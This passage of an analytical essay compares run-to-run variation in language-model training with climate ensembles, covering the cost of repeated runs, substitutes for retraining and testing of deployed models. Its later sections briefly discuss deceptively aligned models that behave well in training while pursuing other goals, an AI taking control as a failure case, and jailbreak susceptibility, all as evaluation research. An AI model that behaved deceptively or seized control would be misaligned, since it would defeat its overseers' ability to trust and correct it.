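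When the model trained on its own answers instead, four of eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, so even three runs would probably have included a success. Mao and colleagues often plot the best run in each group, but the expected best score rises with the number of runs. They used eight runs with random rewards and four with correct ones, so the two groups' best scores are not directly comparable.

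Showing that a new recipe makes failures rarer takes the most runs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, a developer would need about 260 runs of each recipe. That is about 520 runs in total, ten times as many as PolyPythias contains.

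## Why are frontier models apparently trained only once?

Outsiders have little direct evidence of how often companies pretrain a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time, trained at or near the largest scale then possible). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power. The belief that each frontier model comes from a single full pretraining run is mostly an inference from the cost and length of such runs.

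Public cost estimates can't show whether developers train a frontier model more than once. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates the cost of a model's final training run, which it defines as the run that produced the released version, so each model has only one. Experiments, preparatory runs and abandoned models count as other research spending, and so would a complete second run with a new seed. At OpenAI, this other spending came to about $4.5 billion in 2024, enough to cover several repeat runs of its largest model.

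The inference is weaker still for post-training, which can take much less computation to repeat. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, took 1% to 30% as much computation as training the base model. At the lower end of that range, a developer could post-train the same base model many times and release the best result. But the jailbreak experiments showed that repeating only post-training misses the variation that comes from pretraining.

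### What researchers do at smaller scales

Academic papers disclose more about repeated runs, and they show that repetition is rare even for models well below the frontier. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, the study that called repetition with new seeds "uncommon", cites two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion weights that used one run per method. One exception is *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), which used three seeds for most of its 7B designs trained on web text, though some of its other 7B models were single runs.

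Researchers who train only once usually cite the cost. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 1.07 trillion tokens on their 3B experiments alone, so they repeated only the comparison that mattered most to their conclusions. *SPICE* explains that its budget went to tuning settings instead of repeating runs.

The orthogonality study suggests why that can be a sensible choice. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay of one method lowered its loss from 2.544 to 2.481, a drop of 0.063, while the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.001 for models of the same size. Even the largest standard deviation that *SPICE* quotes for a related training method, 0.011 at 134 million weights, is much smaller than the drop from tuning.

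### The cost of a second run

The final training run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, according to Epoch AI. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the middle of these ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 246 million chip-hours, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Those chip-hours are nearly 6,000 times the total for all 25 MultiBERTs, and the chips were much faster.

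Ten runs of Grok 4 would have cost $4.9 billion, more than the $4.1 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on training all its models in 2025. Epoch AI takes the Anthropic figure from The Information.

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research computing at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, had published their spending when they went public. The last two columns of the table below show how much total spending would have risen if each company had done every final run twice or ten times.

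| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Increase for two runs of each | Increase for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10% | 86% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 12% | 111% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 23% | 203% |

The shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to estimate how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost to rent. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. Still, cost alone seems unlikely to rule out a second run. Running everything twice would have added between a tenth and a quarter to these budgets, while running everything ten times would have roughly doubled or tripled them. A company that uses most of its research computing for experiments could free up enough computing for one duplicate by dropping some of them, but it presumably expects to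 learn more from the experiments.

Growth in spending is unlikely to change this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, which would make a comparable run one year after Grok 4 cost about $1.7 billion. Budgets are rising at a similar pace, with Anthropic's spending on computing growing fourfold each year according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A duplicate run would therefore take up about the same share of the budget as before.

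### The cost in time

A frontier run occupies a huge cluster of chips for months. If a developer repeats the run on the same cluster afterwards, the second model finishes months after the first. If both runs share the cluster, each takes about twice as long.

Delay is expensive because training methods and chips keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make a given amount of computation go three times as far each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Suppose a developer wants a model by a certain date, and has to use the methods and chips available when training begins. A run of $L$ years must start $L$ years before that date, so its useful computation is proportional to

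$$L\,e^{-gL}, \qquad g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.40 \text{ per year}$$

The first factor grows because a longer run does more work. The second shrinks because an earlier start means older methods and chips. The product is largest at $L = 1/g$, which is 0.71 years (8.6 months), the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

Training GPT-4.5 twice in a row would take 6 to 11 months, and the recipe would be 3 to 5.5 months old when the first run finished. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a new recipe would by then get 1.3 to 1.6 times as much out of the same computation. So the developer could either train the old model again or use the same chips to train a better one.

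### One large model or ten smaller ones

With a fixed budget, repeating runs also means training smaller models, which have higher losses. The orthogonality study trained models of three sizes, each on 40 tokens per weight. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so one run with 3.1 billion weights used about as much computation as six runs with 1.3 billion or 76 runs with 360 million. With the study's best general method, the loss was 2.024 for the largest model, 2.184 for the middle one and 2.462 for the smallest.

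Researchers usually describe such results with a scaling law, a formula in which loss falls as a power of the computation $C$ towards a floor that no amount of computation can lower. A curve through these three points is

$$\text{loss} = 1.20 + 1.262\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.0985}$$

where $C_0$ is the computation for one 360M run. Three constants can always be made to fit three points, so the good fit is no evidence that the law is right. The curve is only a way to read off values between the measured ones. The table divides the budget of a single 3.1B run into equal parts. Its last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that the computation behind frontier models grows fivefold each year.

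| Runs from the same budget | Loss of each model | Increase in loss | Time for frontier computation to grow this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 2.024 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.08 | 0.06 | 5 months |
| 6 (measured) | 2.184 | 0.16 | 13 months |
| 10 | 2.23 | 0.21 | 17 months |
| 76 (measured) | 2.462 | 0.44 | 32 months |

An increase of 0.21 means that each of the ten models typically gives the correct next token about 19% less probability than the single large model would. A developer who divided the budget this way would trail a competitor who didn't by almost a year and a half in computation.

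Choosing the best of the ten would recover almost none of this. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.001, that lowers the loss by 0.0015, less than a hundredth of the increase caused by the smaller size. The true spread may be somewhat larger, because the study's runs started at different points in the same stream of text and so shared most of their training data, but it would have to be far larger to change the conclusion.

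A developer who cares only about average loss therefore has no reason to train ten models. But runs can differ much more on text unlike their training data. The same study trained its 360M models on ordinary web pages and also tested them on computer code and scientific papers, where the loss varied by 0.06 to 0.10 between runs of the same recipe. On web text, three runs of one recipe had differed by only 0.0015.

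### Runs that nobody could repeat exactly

A second run would also be hard to define if engineers changed the first one partway through. Epoch AI believes that, with some engineering effort, developers can add newly acquired chips during a run. Even if the settings stay the same, new hardware can change the rounding, which was enough to produce a different model in the small experiments.

Decisions made during training are a bigger problem. Suppose the loss jumps in week six, and engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate. The jump may have been bad luck with one seed. Making the same correction in week six of a second run, where nothing has gone wrong, would repeat what the engineers did without their reason for doing it. A fair repetition would need a rule for when to step in, and that rule would be part of the recipe, as would the engineers' judgement if they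 relied on it.

Climate modellers can repeat runs more easily. Kay and colleagues published the CESM code and forcing files and saved restart data for every member at five-year intervals, so that other groups could add members later.

### Resolution or more members

Climate centres face the same choice between one better run and many ordinary ones. A finer grid lets a model represent storms and mountains more realistically, but it requires more computation. Halving the grid spacing in both horizontal directions quadruples the number of grid columns and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation increases about eightfold. At that rate, the computation used for thirty ensemble members on CESM's one-degree grid would be enough for fewer than four on a half-degree grid, or less than half of one on a quarter-degree grid.

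Deser and colleagues think the right balance between resolution and ensemble size depends on the purpose. Simulating some kinds of extreme weather requires high resolution, while estimating the range of possible regional trends requires many members. They suggest that researchers could get both by running a small ensemble at high resolution, training a statistical imitation of the model that takes little compute, and using it to generate as many extra members as they want. Researchers would first have to check the method against existing large ensembles.

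The first CESM ensemble, including its control runs, took over 17 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). Kay and colleagues built the project around measuring internal variability and argue that single runs are "often insufficient" for projections, though they don't directly weigh the computing time against the benefits. Each member took about three weeks. Even if the members had used all the core-hours, each would have needed only about 1,100 cores at a time on average, so a large computer could run many of them side by side, whereas a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips to itself.

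AI companies also have less reason than climate centres to repeat a run. A climate centre wants to know what greenhouse gases will do, and a single run cannot show their effect on a regional trend, however high its resolution. One training run is enough to give an AI company a model it can sell. A second model of the same quality adds little to the product, though it might reveal more about the training recipe.

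Sharing also made the climate ensemble more valuable. Deser and colleagues reported that the CESM project had produced more than 750 peer-reviewed studies by late 2019, and they urged every centre to include a plan for measuring internal variability in all its contributions to the next round of CMIP. A company that kept its duplicate models secret would pay the full cost but benefit only from its own research. Companies therefore probably have little commercial incentive to repeat training runs, although this is a judgement about their interests and not something they have said.

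### Evaluating the process instead of the model

A developer may want to repeat a training run to find out whether a safety method works reliably or happened to work once. Reasons like this are stronger than those based on average quality. The Greek-language study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, advises researchers to measure variation between seeds before comparing recipes. A frontier developer could follow that advice in the small experiments that guide a large run, at a tiny fraction of the large run's cost.

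Kalai, in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, goes further. Kalai works on safety at OpenAI and presented the idea in a talk, without a paper. The thing to evaluate, in this proposal, is the program that trains and aligns a model, because some dangers are impossible to test safely on a finished model in the real world. The procedure is:

1. Build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people or other actors.
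2. Write a definition of failure for each one. It could be an AI that takes control, or a criminal who uses the AI to do great harm.
3. Run the complete training process separately in each environment.
4. Let each simulation play out with the resulting model, and count the failures.

If the environments are drawn at random, a long series of successes guarantees with high probability that failures are rare. As with rare outcomes in repeated training, ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 successes in a row. If each environment cost as much as training Grok 4, the total would be about $147 billion. Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive and that making it efficient is an open problem.

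This differs from an initial-condition ensemble because the training data and the surrounding world change from run to run. It is more like testing a climate model on hundreds of invented planets than running it thirty times for one Earth. If the process failed in one environment, it would take several runs in that environment to tell whether the environment or the seed caused the failure. The distinction doesn't matter for the guarantee, since failures from either cause count towards the failure rate.

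The guarantee covers only new environments drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Kalai says that the designers would therefore have to choose a distribution from which the real world could plausibly have been drawn. Kalai prefers many varied simulations to one careful imitation of reality, because there is no guarantee if the single imitation is wrong.

A developer could afford hundreds of runs only with small models, and would then have to assume that the large model fails no more often than the small ones. That assumption may be wrong, because Zhao and colleagues found that the share of runs that learned a given ability changed with the size of the network.

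### Testing the model that people will use

The case against repeating a training run starts with the fact that users will interact with only one model. If it gives dangerous advice, it doesn't help them that nine other models trained the same way would have refused. Tests of that model measure its behaviour directly, while tests of models from other runs provide evidence about it only to the extent that the training recipe produces similar models.

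Testing a model is also cheaper than training it again. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on running its models for users, according to Epoch AI. The estimated cost of another Grok 4 training run would have covered more than three months of that spending, enough to run a very large number of test questions.

Even a developer who expects some runs to turn out badly may do better to train one model and start again only after a failure. Suppose 20% of runs produce an unacceptable model, and tests always detect it. This approach then needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, runs. Training two models from the beginning costs more, and both still fail 4% of the time. The main advantage of the second run is that it saves months if the first one fails.

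This argument holds only if the tests reveal the problem, and no adequate test exists for some behaviour. No developer can safely check what a model would do with real power over a company or an army. Repeated training runs can't show this directly either, but if models trained with the same recipe behave very differently in the most similar situations that are safe to test, a developer has less reason to trust any one of them where testing is unsafe.

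Repeating a training run is also more useful when a developer plans to reuse the recipe. If the ACE2.5 team had trained only one climate network, and it had happened to be one of the two good ones, the team could have tested it thoroughly and rightly released it. Only at the next retraining would the team have discovered that the recipe doesn't reliably produce good networks. This benefit is smaller for a frontier developer, because computation grows so quickly, fivefold a year, that the next model will rarely use the same recipe.

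## What can be inferred about a model that was trained only once?

Climate scientists also have only one real outcome to study, the Earth's. They rearrange the observed weather into many alternative histories to estimate how differently the recent climate could have turned out by chance. This works because a century of weather contains many nearly independent winters and summers. A training run provides no comparable record, so AI developers have to rely on substitutes for repeated training that require less compute, and most of these miss the variation that arises early in pretraining.

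### Building an ensemble from one Earth

Suppose a region's winters warmed by 2 K over 50 years. Some of that warming may be chance. The record doesn't show how much, but it does show how widely single winters scatter around the trend, and that scatter limits how far chance can shift the trend itself. If $n$ winters vary independently around a straight line with standard deviation $s$, chance gives the fitted change over the whole period a standard deviation of

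$$n\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

For 50 winters, this is about 0.49 $s$. In a region where winter temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 K, the measured trend will typically differ from the forced trend by about 1 K.

Real winters are not fully independent, and neighbouring regions tend to be warm or cold together. McKinnon, Poppick and colleagues (2017), in *An "Observational Large Ensemble" to Compare Observed and Modeled Temperature Trend Uncertainty*, therefore reshuffled the observed weather instead of relying on a formula. They began with North American winter temperatures. McKinnon and Deser (2018), in *Internal Variability and Regional Climate Trends in an Observational Large Ensemble*, extended the method to all seasons, to rainfall and to every continent except Antarctica. They describe the climate at place $i$ in year $t$ as

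$$x_{i,t} = a_i + b_i F_t + \sum_{m=1}^{3} c_{i,m} M_{m,t} + e_{i,t}$$

Here $a_i$ is the place's baseline climate, $F_t$ is the course of the forced change over time, and $b_i$ is how strongly the place responds to it. The three $M$ terms are slow patterns of ocean temperature, including El Niño, and $e_{i,t}$ is everything else, which is mostly weather. The procedure is:

1. Estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$ from observations for 1921 to 2014.
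2. Create new histories of the ocean patterns that keep their usual rhythm but change the timing.
3. Cut the remaining weather into two-year blocks and draw blocks at random, with replacement, to fill a new record. Each block covers the whole map, so places that were cold together stay cold together.
4. Combine the new ocean patterns and weather into one surrogate history, and repeat until there are 1,000.
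5. Add the same forced response, estimated from climate models, to all of them.

The last step needs climate models because the observed trend combines the forced response with one instance of random variability, and reshuffling cannot separate the two. Flexible methods can easily confuse them, as Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) show in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* for neural networks that learn to predict regional climate from emissions. On a standard benchmark that averages only three climate runs per scenario, a simple linear formula beat a large neural network on three of four measures, partly because such networks can learn random fluctuations as if emissions caused them. With averages of 50 runs, a neural network predicted rainfall better than the linear formula did.

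### Testing the method where the answer is known

Nobody knows the true spread for the real Earth, so the researchers tested their method on a climate model. They treated one member of the CESM ensemble, which then had 40 members, as the only record. They built surrogate histories from it and compared the spread of 50-year trends in those histories with the spread among the 40 actual members. They repeated this for each member.

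Deser and colleagues report that the error for annual temperature trends was generally below 20% over most of the world's land. For single seasons, McKinnon and Deser found errors below 11% at most locations, but errors reached 50% to 60% in the worst places, such as the Amazon from December to February. The surrogates usually varied too little, because reshuffling breaks the links between blocks, and because 94 years cannot contain every possible sequence of weather.

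The researchers could then check the climate model, CESM, against the surrogates. CESM overestimated the spread of 50-year temperature trends by up to 50% in parts of western North America and northern Eurasia, and by up to 100% in tropical highlands. For North American winters, McKinnon and colleagues found an average overestimate of 32%. This extra spread makes warming look less certain. With the observed variability, 54% of North American locations had at least a 95% chance of warming between 1966 and 2015, compared with 31% to 40% with the model's variability and the same number of histories.

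The method assumes that warming has not changed the variability. It also requires a record much longer than the system's memory. McKinnon and colleagues consider it unsuitable for sea surface temperature because each year resembles the one before, so a short record contains few independent samples.

The same problem is more extreme for a training run that has settled in one basin, so reshuffling its late checkpoints would not show where training with another seed would have ended.

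The validation step, however, carries over directly from climate research. Researchers can take a suite of fully repeated training runs, pretend that only one exists, apply a method that needs less compute to it, and compare the result with the other runs.

### Substitutes for full retraining

Developers have five main ways to study run-to-run variation without repeating a large pretraining run.

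| Substitute | What varies | What it misses | Comparison with full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training of small models | Every random choice in training | Effects that appear only in larger models | Partial, up to a few billion weights |
| Branching from a late checkpoint | Random choices after the branch | Differences that arise before the branch | Yes, in small image classifiers |
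| New random weights in some layers | How those layers relearn their task | Differences in what the other layers learned | None |
| Repeated fine-tuning | Random choices in fine-tuning | Differences from pretraining | Yes, up to 3 billion weights |
| Noise between checkpoints | Fluctuation late in one run | Other basins | Yes, for test scores at 1 billion weights |

Training small models repeatedly is the only substitute for retraining a frontier model that repeats the whole of training. But a behaviour that small models never learn can't vary between them, so the fifty PolyPythias runs cannot show whether two frontier models from one recipe would handle a week-long task differently. Even for abilities that both small and large models can learn, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of successful runs changes with size. Nobody has published repeated runs of a frontier model, so extrapolations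 from small models can't be checked.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a small image classifier, copied it partway through, and continued training the copies on different random batches. They then measured the distance between two finished copies as the rate at which they disagreed, divided by the rate expected if their errors were independent. For example, if two classifiers with ten categories are each wrong on 10% of images, independent errors would make them disagree on 18.9%. If they actually disagree on 10%, their distance is 0.53.

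Copies of a classifier made after the first two or three of 200 passes through the data ended in the same basin. Beyond that point, the later the researchers made the copies, the more alike the finished classifiers were, and they were always more alike than two independent runs. Neither a changing learning rate nor a lack of time to settle explains the result, because the learning rate stayed constant and the late copies had enough time.

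Branching late in training therefore takes the least compute but reveals the least about how runs can vary. Ten branches from a point 90% of the way through training together take about as much compute as one extra run, but almost everything that could have differed between them is already fixed. Branching after 1% of training would sample much more of the variation, but each branch would take 99% of the compute of a full run. The best point to branch is also less clear for language models, because Liu and colleagues found that a small one was most sensitive to perturbation in the middle of training.

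A developer could force late branches further apart with a larger perturbation. Kwok and colleagues found that even a network stable against ordinary training noise diverges if the perturbation is large enough, and they suggest using this to make the members of a voting ensemble more diverse. But the spread would then depend on the perturbation size the developer chose, so it would not estimate the effect of a new seed.

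In the Qwen experiment of Zhao and colleagues, all 80 runs started with new random weights in some layers but inherited most of their layers from the same pretrained model. The inherited layers could change during further training, but they started identical, so the experiment could not show different ways of learning the underlying knowledge. Zhao and colleagues also found that small networks trained from scratch split into groups, which makes the Qwen result more plausible. But those networks learned other tasks, and nobody has checked whether 80 Qwen models separately pretrained from scratch would split in the same way.

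Repeated fine-tuning is the most thoroughly tested substitute for repeated pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers and then guide the training of another model. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

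On held-out data like their training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and the others to score its choice. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen answers clearly lower scores than those from the same pretraining run did, and this gap remained at 3 billion weights. On two of the three tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

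Eisenstein and colleagues also combined five reward models and used them to choose summaries. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model:

| Reward models used | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One, on average | 85.3% |
| Five from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Repeating only the fine-tuning gave less than half the improvement of repeating both stages. The difference was small on a task that rewarded factual accuracy, where all the models tended to use the same simple strategy of writing short summaries.

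Image classifiers show a similar gap. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of five classifiers that vote on each picture. Groups from five separate pretraining runs were 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points more accurate than groups from a single run. The researchers tried to close this gap by restarting training from a fine-tuned model with a higher learning rate, to make the copies differ more. With the best settings, this closed about 40% to 80% of the gap in five of six comparisons and widened it in the sixth. Models pushed out of the pre-train basin altogether lost the benefit of pretraining and got worse.

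Voting accuracy measures only indirectly how much models differ, because it also depends on how accurate each model is. But the results of both studies agree with the jailbreak experiments, in which models kept traces of their pretraining run after post-training.

Noise between checkpoints tracks seed noise across tests, and it also helps in judging score predictions for a large model with only one run. When Heineman and colleagues predicted a 13-billion-weight model's scores from smaller models, the predictions tended to be worse on tests where the large model's scores fluctuated more across its last 30 checkpoints ($R^2$ of 0.43). A developer whose model misses its predicted score can therefore check whether the gap is larger than ordinary fluctuation before looking for a cause.

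### Path dependence

One good model is weak evidence about its recipe unless the developer already knows how much the recipe's runs vary. By the formula for rare outcomes, a single success is compatible at 95% confidence with a recipe that fails in up to 95% of runs. If the developer knew that all runs of the recipe turn out alike, one success would be enough to show that the recipe works.

The online essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes this as a question of path dependence, meaning how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is low, training arrives at much the same solution despite early accidents. If it is high, whatever a model happens to learn first shapes what it learns later, and different runs can reach different solutions.

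The essay imagines two mutually exclusive features. One makes a model accept correction, and the other makes it deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. If whichever feature appears first persists, the final model depends on an early accident, but a check partway through training will reveal which kind of model is developing. If a more powerful mechanism later replaces both features, every run ends the same way, and the earlier check does not show what the final model will be like.

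High and low path dependence each have advantages for alignment. If path dependence is low, a safety result from one run should apply to others, and two companies with similar training recipes should get similarly aligned models. Researchers could also predict the outcome from general principles, such as a preference for simple solutions, without tracing the order in which a model learns things.

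If path dependence is high, developers could examine a model's goals while it is still simple enough to understand, and expect their findings to hold as it becomes more capable. A small amount of human feedback or a few special training examples early on might also shape the final model. But another company would have to copy a safe training procedure very exactly. According to the essay, this might be less dangerous if a careless copy also damaged the model's abilities, because the company would then notice the mistake.

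The argument for early checks assumes that runs that differ from each other still stay consistent over time. The essay treats consistency between runs and consistency over time as separate questions, and leaves open whether they trade off against each other. A recipe can lack both, as with the ACE2.5 climate networks, whose long-run errors differed between seeds and grew late in pretraining.

One reader of the essay pointed out that induction heads, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes, which suggests low path dependence. Another cited earlier experiments in which pretraining made it harder for a model to adapt to new data, which suggests the opposite. A third doubted that path dependence is either high or low across all of machine learning, and proposed treating it as something developers could choose when they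 design a training process.

What can be inferred from one run also seems to depend on the behaviour being tested. Any one of McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERTs would have represented the training recipe well on ordinary sentences, but not on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

### Where the comparison with climate fails

Physicists can test the equations behind a climate ensemble separately from the ensemble, and they can keep comparing its members with new real weather. Training an AI model ends with a fixed set of weights, and developers have no comparable equations for predicting how the model will respond to an unfamiliar input.

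Even if a model was trained only once, developers can experiment on the finished model by giving it the same task a thousand times with one detail changed. Climate scientists can't experiment on the Earth this way, for example by rerunning the winter of 1985 with slightly less carbon dioxide.

All deployed copies of a model come from the same training run, so they share any fault that run produced. Suppose 1% of a recipe's runs have some serious fault. Among a thousand separately trained models, about ten would have it, and the chance that none did would be less than one in 20,000. If a company instead trains one model and deploys a thousand copies, the expected number of faulty copies is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no copy has the fault and a 1% chance that all of them do.

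Using one copy to check another's work doesn't remove this risk, because both have the same weaknesses. Sharing only part of the training can also cause problems. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models that shared only a pretraining run gave overly high scores to the outputs that the others selected.

### Testing the deployed model, and faults that all runs share

Developers can reject a bad model and train another, so a released model is not a random sample of what its recipe produces. This strengthens the case for testing the model directly. Suppose 20% of runs produce a model with a dangerous tendency, and tests catch 90% of those models without rejecting any good ones. Out of 100 runs, 80 good models and 2 dangerous ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. Without the test results, a developer who knew the recipe perfectly would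 still estimate that chance at 20%.

If the tests can't detect the tendency at all, a model that passes still has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Other runs could reveal that risk only if some of them showed the tendency where developers could observe it.

Sibling models can sometimes help even when nobody knows the right answer. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences, the usual test. They disagreed more when another model was trained to score well with one of them and began producing unusual answers. Measuring that disagreement required no human judgement of the answers, so a developer could use it as a warning that the recipe had left some of the reward models' behaviour to chance.

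Comparing training runs does not reveal a fault that they all share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with five reward models from different pretraining runs, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries from a model trained in a similar way became twice as long. The reward models all scored these outputs higher, so combining the reward models did not help.

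Climate models have shared faults too. O'Reilly, Befort and colleagues found that atmospheric circulation outside the tropics varies too weakly from decade to decade in climate models, so projections understate the range of possible regional climates. Running more members of the same models would have repeated the error. Even comparing models from different research centres may not reveal a fault common to the whole field, and AI companies that train on similar text could face the same difficulty. O'Reilly and colleagues could correct the projections because they had observations of the real atmosphere, but AI developers have no equivalent observations of how a model behaves in situations too dangerous to test.
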